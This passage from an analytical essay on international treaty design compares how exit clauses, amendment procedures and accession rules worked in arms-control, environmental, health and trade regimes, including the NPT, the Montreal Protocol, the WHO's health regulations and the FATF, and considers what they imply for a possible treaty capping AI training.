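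Sceptics can say that the treaty lasted only until one party wanted the weapons it prohibited, and that the exit clause let that party judge its own reasons for leaving. Functionalists can answer that it lasted thirty years and that the withdrawal did not end arms control. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, the two presidents signed a treaty to reduce each country's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Russia had little ability to penalise the United States for leaving, so the case is better evidence about an unequal balance of power than about the notice period. It is also unclear whether the superpowers would have signed a permanent treaty in 1972 without the exit clause. They had insisted on a similar clause in the 1963 test ban.

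North Korea used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exit clause as a bargaining tool. In March 1993, after international inspectors had asked for access to two suspected nuclear waste sites, it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The notice period gave diplomats time to negotiate, but the threat to leave also helped North Korea obtain benefits.

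That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The other parties never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. The sanctions came from outside the treaty, which is consistent with Koremenos's argument about unwritten punishment, but they came too late to stop North Korea from building a bomb.

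North Korea acquired nuclear material and expertise while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and kept both when it left. A right to leave is especially dangerous if membership helps a state prepare to break the rules. Yet no other member left in the following twenty years. Evidently, most members valued the treaty more than the freedom to leave it.

New START, which took effect in 2011, ended differently. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each for ten years, and allowed a single extension of up to five years. They agreed to the full extension in early 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although it said it would keep to the main limits. The treaty had no clause that allowed suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Inspections, which had stopped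 during the pandemic, never resumed.

The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor in force. Its fixed term had made it easier for both sides to commit, but also allowed it to end without either side taking the political risk of withdrawing. The parties also could not simply rely on what they had learned during the first term, as in Koremenos's model, because their relationship had changed so much, above all through the war in Ukraine.

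### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently shown how little a state can lose by leaving a treaty whose benefits others can't withhold. It left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time after a change of president. The agreement lets each government choose its own emissions target, so the United States gained little freedom by leaving. Even a shallow treaty can evidently lose members if a government objects to it on principle.

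The Paris Agreement is close to the row with a price of 2 in the escape-price example. A state can leave with a year's notice and return thirty days after depositing the papers to rejoin. This made it easy for the next US government to rejoin, but other countries could not rely on the United States to stay.

In January 2026 President Trump announced withdrawals from 66 international bodies, including the UN's framework convention on climate change. Helfer points out that leaving the convention also takes a country out of the Paris Agreement. That may be harder to reverse than leaving only the Paris Agreement, since American lawyers disagree about whether a president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote. The United States also left the World Health Organization (WHO) that month, a year after giving notice. It had already rejected amendments to the international health rules.

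These exits were withdrawals, not temporary suspensions with an agreed penalty, and new evidence about the treaties' effects doesn't explain them well. Functionalists could still describe them as the kind of domestic shock that flexible agreements should absorb. But the WHO lost its largest source of government funding, and the other members had no benefit of similar value to withhold from the United States. The United States had joined in 1948 on the condition that it could leave with a year's notice. That condition made membership acceptable to Congress, but it also allowed the country to leave easily more than 75 years later.

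Domestic law can make it harder to leave a treaty even if the treaty itself does not. Helfer identifies 39 countries whose constitutions give the legislature a role in withdrawing from at least some treaties. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not withdraw from the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government cancelled its notice of withdrawal. An American president can in practice withdraw from most treaties without Congress's approval, so a commitment by the United States is less secure than the same commitment by a country whose parliament must approve withdrawal.

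### Which treaties benefit

The evidence on trade supports the functionalists. Governments can reverse a suspension, their partners can see it and respond in kind, and a country that leaves an agreement loses access to markets. Under those conditions, escape clauses that are moderately burdensome to use have probably led states to accept deeper commitments and to keep them. The case is much weaker for escape clauses that impose almost no burden.

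The sceptics have the better case on treaties whose benefits reach outsiders, such as climate agreements, and on treaties limiting weapons that a state can keep after it leaves. Such treaties may still need exit rights, since great powers would probably refuse to sign without them. But an exit clause gives the other members little protection. They need a benefit they can withhold from a state that leaves, or enough warning to respond before that state gains a decisive advantage.

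An AI treaty would belong mostly in this group. A cap on training could survive a state's withdrawal if that state had to remain under inspection during its notice period and needed longer than the notice period to pull ahead. Three months' notice, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, might be enough against a state that still had to build its data centres, but probably not against one that already had the chips.

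## Will states accept rules that can change after they join?

A right to leave gives a government little protection if leaving would hurt it more than an unwelcome new rule. Governments therefore also want a say in how the rules change while they are members. How much say they keep depends on how much fresh consent a change requires.

A unanimity rule protects a reluctant state most, because that state can block a change for everyone. Amendments that bind only the states that ratify them protect it less, tacit acceptance protects it less still, and binding majority votes protect it least.

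Existing treaties cover the whole of this range.

| Procedure | What it can change | Who can stop or avoid a change | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review | Political commitments, not the treaty | Any party | Final document at 4 of 11 conferences |
| Biological Weapons Convention review | Political commitments, not the treaty | Any party | Nine conferences |
| Montreal Protocol amendment | Any provision, including the substances covered | Each state, by not ratifying | Five amendments |
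| International Health Regulations amendment | Any provision | Each state, by rejecting it in time | Three since 2005 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention annex change | Lists of chemicals and technical provisions | More than a third of the states voting, once a party has objected | Two minor changes, then new chemicals in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Amounts and dates for substances already covered | More than a third of the states voting, or half of either the developing or the other countries | Adjustments at seven meetings |

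### When every party must agree

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is so hard to amend that its parties have never done it. A majority of all parties must approve an amendment, including the five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That gives more than thirty states a veto, and even a successful amendment would bind only the states that ratified it.

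The parties instead review the treaty about every five years. A review conference can agree on steps to carry out the treaty, but it cannot change the parties' legal obligations, and it adopts a final document only by consensus. The last conference to adopt one was in 2010. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied.

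The 2026 conference also failed. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet, announced that he would not put the text forward, so no state formally blocked it.

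By then the delegates had already cut a lot from the text to try to reach agreement. The first draft had referred to Iran's non-compliance with its obligations, expressed concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and called directly on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that all three passages were gone by the last day. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure on a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. Avoiding that focus might have helped, but Viet said delegates had difficulties with more than one section.

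The failure left every party's obligations unchanged. A consensus rule protects a government from new commitments, but it also lets a few states stop the rest from responding to events or even restating what they agreed on earlier.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a looser amendment rule, under which an amendment binds the states that accept it once a majority of parties have done so. Its parties have not amended it either. Instead, they have used review conferences. The 1986 conference set up a yearly exchange of information about laboratories and outbreaks, but the exchange is not legally binding and many parties do not take part.

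In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on inspections that the parties had been negotiating since 1995. It then tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and that year's review conference had to adjourn for twelve months. The other parties could legally have gone ahead, since a protocol would have bound only the states that ratified it. They did not, presumably because they saw little value in inspections that left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry. An important state can thus block a change without a formal veto.

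The Biological Weapons Convention has kept up with biology better than this record suggests, because its central rule is about purpose. It bans biological agents of types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Review conferences have confirmed that this includes artificially created agents, so states did not have to amend the text to cover genetic engineering. Negotiators could write an AI treaty the same way if they wanted to ban a purpose, such as building certain autonomous weapons. A fixed cap on computing power, however, will go out of date as algorithms improve.

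### When each state decides for itself

The Kigali Amendment shows how far a treaty can change if each state must ratify the change for itself. Adopted in 2016 after seven years of negotiation, it extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. It needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, which it did at the start of 2019. The parties also set different timetables. Richer countries had to start cutting their use of HFCs in 2019, most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024, and a smaller group that includes India and several Gulf states has until 2028 to do the same.

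By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Algeria were among the 22 that had not. The protocol's earlier amendments, which have had more time, each had 197 ratifications, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

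This is an impressive result for a voluntary procedure, but the protocol gives states strong reasons to ratify. A fund pays for much of the work in developing countries, and the parties have just agreed to give it $695 million for 2027 to 2029. From 2033, states that have accepted the HFC rules must also stop trading HFCs with states that have not. The effects are already visible in world production and consumption of HFCs, which peaked in 2023 and fell the following year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

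Delay matters less for refrigerants than it would for AI. A country that ratifies eight years late adds some warming but gains no lasting advantage over the countries that ratified first. If China lowered its cap on AI training and the United States did not follow, China would probably raise its cap again in less than eight years.

### When silence counts as consent

Tacit acceptance is faster. The World Health Organization uses it for the International Health Regulations, which require governments to watch for dangerous outbreaks and report them. The WHO's assembly of member states adopts an amendment, in practice by consensus, and it then binds every party that does not reject it before a deadline. A state that rejects it in time remains bound by the old version.

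The assembly has amended the present regulations, which date from 2005, three times. In 2014 it made certificates of vaccination against yellow fever valid for life. In 2022 it cut the time for rejecting future amendments from eighteen months to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that amendment and so kept the longer period. The amendment would have sped up the process by which they acquire new duties, though it added no particular duty itself.

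The third set of amendments was a response to the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments submitted more than 300 proposals, and the Biden administration was among the first to call for reform. After almost two years of negotiation, the assembly adopted a much reduced package by consensus on 1 June 2024. The package created a level of alert above the existing emergency level, called a "pandemic emergency". It required each state to name a national authority for the regulations, set up a committee to help with implementation, and included a promise to help poorer countries find money. It also added "addressing misinformation and disinformation" to the capacities states should develop.

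The WHO notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, which gave most of them until 19 July 2025 to object. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO and declared that the amendments would have no binding force on the country. But withdrawal took a year, and an order to American officials did not count as a formal rejection of the amendments. If the administration had done nothing more, they would have applied to the United States from September 2025.

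On 18 July, one day before the deadline, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the United States had rejected the amendments. They argued that the amendments were vaguely worded, would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, and threatened Americans' freedom of speech and privacy. They also complained that the amendments did too little about China's influence over the organisation. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, expressed regret and replied that the amendments gave the WHO no power over national health policy.

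Tedros was right about lockdowns, because the regulations define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice and the amendments kept that definition. The complaint about speech did have a basis in the amendments' line about misinformation, although that line left each government to decide what to do. Israel and Italy also rejected the amendments, which took effect for most other parties on 19 September 2025.

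This is the clearest recent case of a government refusing a change on grounds of sovereignty, and functionalists cannot easily explain it. The amendments required little, and a trial period or better information would not have won over an administration that objected to the WHO's authority itself. The remark about China fits the realist view slightly better, but the amendments offered China no obvious gain. An election between the adoption of the amendments and the deadline seems to have decided the matter, a factor that has little weight in either theory.

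The procedure may have sharpened the conflict. If the amendments had needed ratification, the Trump administration could have ignored them. Because silence would have meant consent, it had to reject them publicly to avoid being bound, and opponents of the WHO had a deadline to campaign around. Tacit acceptance otherwise worked as its designers intended. The United States opted out without legal penalty, and the new rules took effect in most of the world less than sixteen months after their adoption.

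### When an objection only leads to a vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also treats silence as consent, but an objection has a different effect, since under Article XV a single vote against an ordinary amendment defeats it. The parties can change the convention's annexes more easily if the change is technical or administrative or concerns the lists of chemicals. But the convention requires an ordinary amendment to change the rules for challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice on another's territory.

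The director-general of the organisation that runs the convention first evaluates any proposal to change an annex, and then an Executive Council of 41 members considers it. If the Council recommends the change, the parties have 90 days to object. If none does, the change binds all of them 180 days after the director-general announces its approval. If any party objects, the full Conference of the parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus, and a change it approves also binds the parties that objected.

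Before March 2018, the parties had used this route only for two minor changes. That month, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. Novichok agents were not on the convention's lists. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them to the list with the strictest controls, and the Council recommended adopting the proposal in January 2019. Russia, which denied any part in the attack, objected within the 90 days. It had also proposed its own list, which included chemicals it associated with Western research.

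The proposals went to the Conference, and the governments negotiated. Russia revised its proposal, and on 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. They took effect in June 2020 and were the first additions to the lists since the convention came into force in 1997.

Russia may have compromised partly because it expected to lose a vote. In June 2018 the parties had voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia said this went beyond the convention and should have required an amendment, but it remained a party. Its concession in 2019 was also fairly small, because the convention already banned using any toxic chemical as a weapon. Listing the Novichok agents mainly added duties to declare them and admit inspectors.

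### When a majority can bind the rest

The most far-reaching power in the table is in Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Expert panels first assess the science and the available substitutes. A party may then propose an adjustment, which the secretariat must circulate at least six months before a meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The adjustment normally binds every party six months after the official notice, without ratification or a right to opt out.

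Individual adjustments can look minor. One from 1995, in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, replaces the words "three point one" with "two point eight" in the limit on a class of substitute chemicals. But together, adjustments have had a very large effect. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. After adjustments in 1990 and 1992, they had to stop consuming them almost entirely from January 1996. No parliament had to ratify either adjustment. In 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of the substitutes by about ten years. The latest entry in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* dates from 2018.

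The parties have adopted all these adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows whether a large state would obey one it had voted against. The possibility of a vote may still have made reluctant governments more willing to compromise, as it perhaps did with Russia in 2019. It also helped that the largest producers mostly favoured tighter limits once their companies had developed substitutes.

States also limited this power. An adjustment can change the amount or the date for a substance that the treaty already covers, but adding a substance requires an amendment, which is why HFCs needed the Kigali Amendment. Under the 1987 wording, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* preserves, a decision to add a substance would take effect once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The present text omits this rule. Each government therefore decides for itself whether to accept controls on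 a new group of chemicals, and the majority can then decide how strict those controls are.

The voting rule has also changed. In 1987 the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large consumers could together have blocked an adjustment. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace that test with the two separate majorities. This change and the fund were part of a package that helped bring in China and India. The industrial countries gave up a voting advantage to gain members without whom the controls would eventually have failed.

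The original text also made it harder to relax one important control than to tighten it. The cut to half of the 1986 level would happen unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided to stop it. Tightening required the same share of votes but only half of consumption. This arrangement would reassure a state that feared weak rules more than strict ones.

### The argument over lawmaking without consent

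Some scholars want much more majority lawmaking. The economist William Nordhaus has called the unanimity requirement a recipe for inaction on global problems, since the states that would bear most of the cost can stay out. The lawyer Andrew Guzman made the same case in 2012. He argued that because every state can refuse, negotiators aim for what the least willing important state will accept, and many changes that would make the world as a whole better off never happen. He proposed a modest remedy in which international organisations would produce more nonbinding rules and governments would give these some weight even if they had not agreed to them.

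Others doubt that procedures like the Montreal Protocol's bypass state consent. Scott, in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, finds that innovations in environmental treaties push at the boundaries of the law but do not depart significantly from the principle of consent. Much as Hathaway argued about delegation in general, a state that ratified the protocol agreed to its adjustment procedure. Jutta Brunnée, writing in 2002 about the regular meetings of parties to environmental treaties, put more weight on how rules are made. Formal consent alone does not guarantee that a government will take a rule seriously, but a government that has taken part in a fair and open process may treat the result as binding in practice.

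National courts can be stricter about rules made after a state joins a treaty. In 2006 an American appeals court considered later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. It held that the decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce, partly because treating them as law might have meant that Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body. The decisions were not adjustments under Article 2(9), so the ruling did not settle whether American courts could enforce those. Even so, a government can agree to a treaty's revision procedure and find that the resulting rules have uncertain legal force in its own courts.

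Helfer (2008), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, asks whether states will comply with rules that others have imposed on them. Requiring consent leaves too many states outside an agreement, but states bound without their consent may break the rules. Suppose seven of ten states would willingly lower a limit, and a vote binds the other three as well. If the three have no reason to cheat once the rest comply, the vote improves on a voluntary agreement. If they gain by cheating, only the seven will observe the limit, and some of them may then stop because they agreed only on the understanding that their rivals would comply too. Helfer thinks that conditions favourable to imposed rules have existed in some efforts against terrorism, in environmental protection and in human rights. Conditions look less favourable for a cap on AI training, since a state gains most from exceeding the cap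 when everyone else observes it.

Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, found that formal international law remained largely consensual in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism, even though there was strong pressure in these fields to overcome vetoes. Powerful states got around it by acting alone or through small informal groups, which were often strongly hierarchical. A small state that defends its right to refuse a treaty change may therefore find that the real decisions are made in a body where it has no vote.

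### How much revision power states have given up

This record suggests that states give up control over revision when they can foresee the worst outcome. Under the Montreal Protocol, no adjustment could demand more than an end to the use of chemicals that each party had already agreed to control, and a ministry could estimate what that would cost. Governments would have seen the adjustments of the 1990s very differently if the majority could also have added any chemical it liked. Foreseeability describes the record better than the idea that states give up this control only on technical matters. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention partly support that idea, since both reserve the easy procedures for numbers and lists, but technical changes could still be expensive, as the adjustments of the 1990s closed down an industry's main products.

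Realists expect powerful states to insist on a veto, and this holds for nuclear weapons and the use of force, but not for treaties in general. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's amendment rule fits the expectation well, and so does the UN Security Council. After the attacks of September 2001, the Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Any of its five permanent members could have blocked the order, while other governments had to carry it out. However, no state has a veto over adjustments to the Montreal Protocol or changes to the chemical weapons lists, and the United States, Russia and China have accepted both.

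The evidence is also mixed for the functionalists' conjecture that uncertainty makes states want more control over decisions. It fits the health regulations, where nobody can predict the next epidemic and every state may opt out, but not the Montreal Protocol, where governments agreed to binding votes in 1987 even though the science was unsettled. The protocol's expert panels may explain the difference, since they assured each government that a vote would follow an assessment it could check.

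The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that states will give up control where security is at stake. No state can veto changes to the treaty's lists of chemicals, and Russia remained a party after a serious defeat in a vote. But the rules on challenge inspections are hard to change, and the leading powers had largely stopped relying on chemical weapons before they signed. No great power has let a majority tighten limits on a weapon it considered essential.

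Greater fear might make states more willing to accept rules that can change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to care less about preserving sovereignty when they believe more strongly in a large-scale danger, and points out that fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections they might otherwise have refused. The amendment rule of the same treaty suggests a limit to this effect, because the nuclear powers still would not let others rewrite the obligations that governments had accepted.

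The Montreal Protocol's original voting rule may be a more promising model for a cap on AI training than its present one. If lowering the cap required the support of members with, say, three-quarters of the total computing power, the United States could block it alone, and China might also be able to if the required share were high enough. Both would then give up much less sovereignty than members without a veto. But their shares will change, and every new member with large data centres will change them further.

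## Who may join later, and on what terms?

Governments that agree on how to change a treaty must also decide who will take part in the changes. An entrant usually gains a vote, a share of the benefits and a say in every later revision, so the founders lose some control each time they admit one. Latecomers must accept rules that existing members wrote, often to suit themselves, and can influence only later decisions.

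If a treaty has no accession clause, Article 15 of the Vienna Convention lets a state join only if the negotiators evidently meant to allow it or all the parties later consent, so a single party can usually keep a newcomer out. Most treaties meant to gain members therefore have an accession clause, and these clauses differ a great deal.

### Starting with the most committed states

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that founders can get deeper rules by starting with the most committed states and admitting others in turn. In their model, members vote on a single policy that all must follow.

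Suppose ten states are considering a treaty. One wants a depth of 1, the next a depth of 2, and so on up to 10. If all ten found the treaty and choose the depth by simple majority, they will settle at the median, 5.5. If only the five that want the most depth found it, the median is 8. The other five may join later, but they must accept a depth of 8.

The five founders have a deeper treaty but achieve less at first. Ten states at a depth of 5.5 contribute 55 units of cooperation in all, while five at a depth of 8 contribute 40. If outsiders contribute nothing, the small treaty overtakes the large one only after two more states join, bringing its total to 56.

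Those two states would also get votes. If they are the states that prefer 4 and 5, four of the seven members would prefer a depth of 7 to 8, so a simple majority could weaken the rule. Downs and his colleagues assumed a two-thirds majority, which protects founders better. With that threshold, the depth of 8 in the example would survive a third entrant but not a fourth, because six of the nine members would then prefer 7. Founders who want to keep a deep rule must wait until the newcomers' preferences have changed, or make the rule very hard to weaken.

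Founders also need to give others a reason to join. Like Gruber's reluctant joiners, a state that prefers 5 will accept 8 only if staying out is worse. A treaty may still grow when its members can withhold little from outsiders. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models treaties that build up a benefit everyone shares, such as a more stable climate, and finds that a small founding group can become large over time. But members in this model cooperate only partially with one another, so the finding is less useful to founders who want to demand a lot.

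Sequential admission works badly if the states that matter most are the reluctant ones. In an example from Koremenos and colleagues, German factories dump chemicals into a river that flows to the Netherlands, and an agreement that left Germany out would not help the Dutch. Likewise, if the United States and China preferred depths of 1 and 2, the five keenest states could agree on a very strict cap on AI training, but it would not restrain any state able to exceed it.

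### Must a larger treaty be shallower?

The trade-off between breadth and depth in this model comes from requiring every member to follow the same policy. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, lets each state have its own target, and the trade-off disappears. For example, three states might share a polluted lake, with two keen to clean it up and the third reluctant. Letting the two keen states pollute more would not win over the third, which only wants a lenient limit for itself. All three can gain if the keen states accept strict limits and the reluctant one accepts a loose limit that is still below its present level.

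Gilligan also works through a case with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes a treaty, and the table compares the outcomes when the treaty includes the heavy polluter and when it doesn't.

| Pollution from | No treaty | Treaty without the heavy polluter | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state proposing the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
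| Each of the three similar states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| The heavy polluter | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| All five together | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Admitting the heavy polluter makes the treaty deeper for the three similar states. They gain so much from the polluter's cut in emissions that they will still sign if the proposer asks more of them in return.

However, the heavy polluter would do slightly better by staying out and letting the other four clean up. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that a refusal by any invited state blocks the treaty and restarts negotiations. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation, since real treaties usually take effect once enough states have ratified them. The model shows that including a reluctant member need not weaken a treaty, but it doesn't explain how to get that member to join.

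An AI treaty could set different targets for different states on some duties, such as paying for inspections, but a cap on training is harder to vary. If any system above a certain level were dangerous, a looser cap for the most reluctant state would defeat the treaty's purpose, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a lower cap than China. The trade-off would probably remain, at least for the two leading powers.

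The evidence from trade is mixed. Gilligan notes that GATT began in 1947 with 23 members, and that its founders welcomed very protectionist countries such as India. Yet *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that both GATT and the WTO had their strongest effect on trade when they had the fewest members. As others joined, the effect faded and eventually became statistically insignificant. This is evidence against Gilligan's argument, but it is not decisive, because many later members were former colonies that entered almost automatically. Their entry could have lowered the average effect even if the founders kept every commitment.

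The timing of entry may explain part of the disagreement. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that a large group struggles to make deep commitments in its initial agreement because its members want different things. They expect no such trade-off between size and depth in follow-up agreements. If they are right, founders should worry more about the size of the first group than about later growth.

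Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues ran a broader test in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). They counted the ratifications that 211 global environmental treaties had received by 2006, allowing for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open. Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30 per cent fewer ratifications than others. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Neither did a requirement for unanimous decisions, even though it gives each member a veto.

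Some provisions attracted members. Treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29 per cent more ratifications, and those that offered financial or technical help to all members had 79 per cent more. Treaties that offered help specifically to developing countries had more than seven times as many ratifications as treaties that offered none.

These results suggest that depth deters states less than theorists had assumed, but Bernauer and colleagues note several limits. They recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement provision, and many such provisions may have been too weak to deter anyone. Negotiators are also more likely to offer help when a treaty needs many developing countries, which could account for some of that very large effect. The hardest problems may never have produced a treaty to ratify. A cap on computing power is a numerical target, the one demanding feature that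 did deter states. Aid might persuade poorer countries to accept a cap, but the two states whose signatures matter most would probably be paying for the aid rather than receiving it.

### Four entry rules

Existing institutions leave the decision on entry to different people.

| Entry rule | Example | Who decides | Terms for a latecomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open accession in two classes | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The joining state | Fixed in the text |
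| Negotiated terms | World Trade Organization | The members, in practice by consensus | Common rules plus individual commitments |
| Invitation | OECD and NATO | All the existing members | Common obligations plus whatever members demand |
| Assessment by members | Financial Action Task Force | The members, by consensus | The same standards as for other members |

Any state may join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, without a vote, by depositing a document with the American, British or Russian government. The five members that may keep nuclear weapons are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so no other state can qualify. India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined, could do so only by giving up their weapons. South Africa gave up its weapons and joined in 1991. France and China joined in 1992, more than two decades after the treaty took effect, and were allowed to keep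 theirs.

This rule protects the founders' position but gives them no say over who joins. A latecomer knows exactly what it must accept but cannot negotiate, and India has long objected that the two classes of member are discriminatory. Because entry is open, nobody screens applicants. North Korea, for example, joined in 1985 but did not bring its required inspection agreement into force until 1992.

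The cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no state could race to qualify. An AI treaty that gave special rights to states reaching a certain computing capacity by a future date would encourage such a race.

Any government that controls its own trade policy may apply to join the WTO, but it must negotiate the terms of its entry. It answers questions from a working party that any member may join. It also bargains over tariffs and services with each interested member, and must normally extend any concession to all members. Members can formally admit an applicant by a two-thirds vote, but they look for consensus, which gives each of them considerable power to delay. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* helps to explain this mixture of common rules and individual bargains. Offering every state the same agreement is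 wasteful because states have different costs of compliance, but separate agreements take more effort to negotiate.

China's accession to the World Trade Organization took fifteen years and ended in 2001. China had to accept some terms that founding members had not, including a rule that for twelve years made it easier for other members to restrict imports from China. New members gain a say over later applicants as well as over the rules. Russia applied in 1993 and joined only in 2012. Georgia applied after Russia but joined first, in 2000, and then held up Russia's entry until the two settled a dispute over customs controls on their border.

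Entry by invitation gives members the most discretion. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, may invite any government prepared to take on its obligations, if all members agree. The Council of Europe's convention on AI also uses invitations for states that did not help to negotiate it. When every member must agree, an applicant has to satisfy even the most demanding one. In NATO, this rule let Turkey and Hungary delay Sweden's entry. Sweden and Finland applied together in May 2022, and Finland joined in April 2023, but Sweden had to wait until March 2024 and meanwhile tightened its terrorism laws, as Turkey had demanded.

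### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, comes closest of these bodies to sequential admission. The leaders of the G7 created it with a declaration at their Paris summit in 1989, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. Its sixteen original members were the G7 countries, eight others and the European Commission. In 1990 they issued forty recommendations, including that banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Membership reached 28 within about two years. China joined in 2007, India in 2010 and Indonesia, the fortieth member, in 2023.

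The FATF normally considers a country for membership only if it is important to the world's financial system. An applicant begins as an observer, commits politically to the FATF's recommendations and undergoes an evaluation by experts from other countries, who examine its laws and how well they work. Once admitted, it takes part in decisions, which are made by consensus, and remains subject to evaluation.

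The FATF's standards also affect states that are not members. Regional bodies evaluate their own members in the same way, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to recommendations over which the FATF's 40 members have the final say. The FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat business with a listed country more cautiously, and in the worst cases the FATF asks governments to take countermeasures. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to criminalize the financing of terrorism.

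In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group, recommends the FATF as a model for AI. She argues that the FATF changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification because enough governments took part to make evasion costly. More than 120 countries have adopted its framework for cryptocurrencies. Robert Trager and co-authors have proposed an AI standards body that would certify countries in a similar way.

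The comparison is useful, but the FATF's power comes largely from other countries' dependence on banks in rich countries. It has much less power over the countries where those banks are based. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF did not list it. States that control advanced chips and large data centres could put similar pressure on most countries over AI, but not easily on the United States or China. Wagman accepts that an understanding between the two would be essential.

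### Members choose their friends

Formal rules explain only part of who gets in. Christina Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), which uses data on the membership provisions of more than 300 organisations, compares international organisations to social clubs that admit friends and exclude rivals. Davis explains in *Who Joins the Club?* (2025) that founders often leave entry criteria vague on purpose so that they can decide case by case. Across more than 200 economic organisations, a state was more likely to be a member if it had alliances with existing members or voted like them at the United Nations. Allies also got in faster and on easier terms.

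This helps to explain some odd memberships. Turkey was a founding member of the OECD in 1961 although it was not rich, and Mexico joined in 1994 before it had completed its transition to democracy. Japan and South Korea had help entering the trade regime because they were Cold War allies. Iran applied to the WTO in 1996, but members did not even set up a working party until 2005 because the United States objected.

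In a review of the book, Stone (2023) accepts that the correlations are strong but doubts they show that security is the cause. Allies also tend to share values, economic systems and culture. Rivals of the United States may not apply to some organisations because they expect to be refused. Membership would then still reflect political selection, but the records of accepted and rejected applications would show only part of it.

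Davis's findings support the realist prediction that founders admit states selectively, but she also describes a drawback that realists stress less. Members rarely expel one another, so an organisation that admits too many friendly states usually has to keep them as members after their interests change. Stone cites the WTO, which had grown to 164 members by 2023. Its main round of negotiations was deadlocked, and governments had turned to smaller trade agreements.

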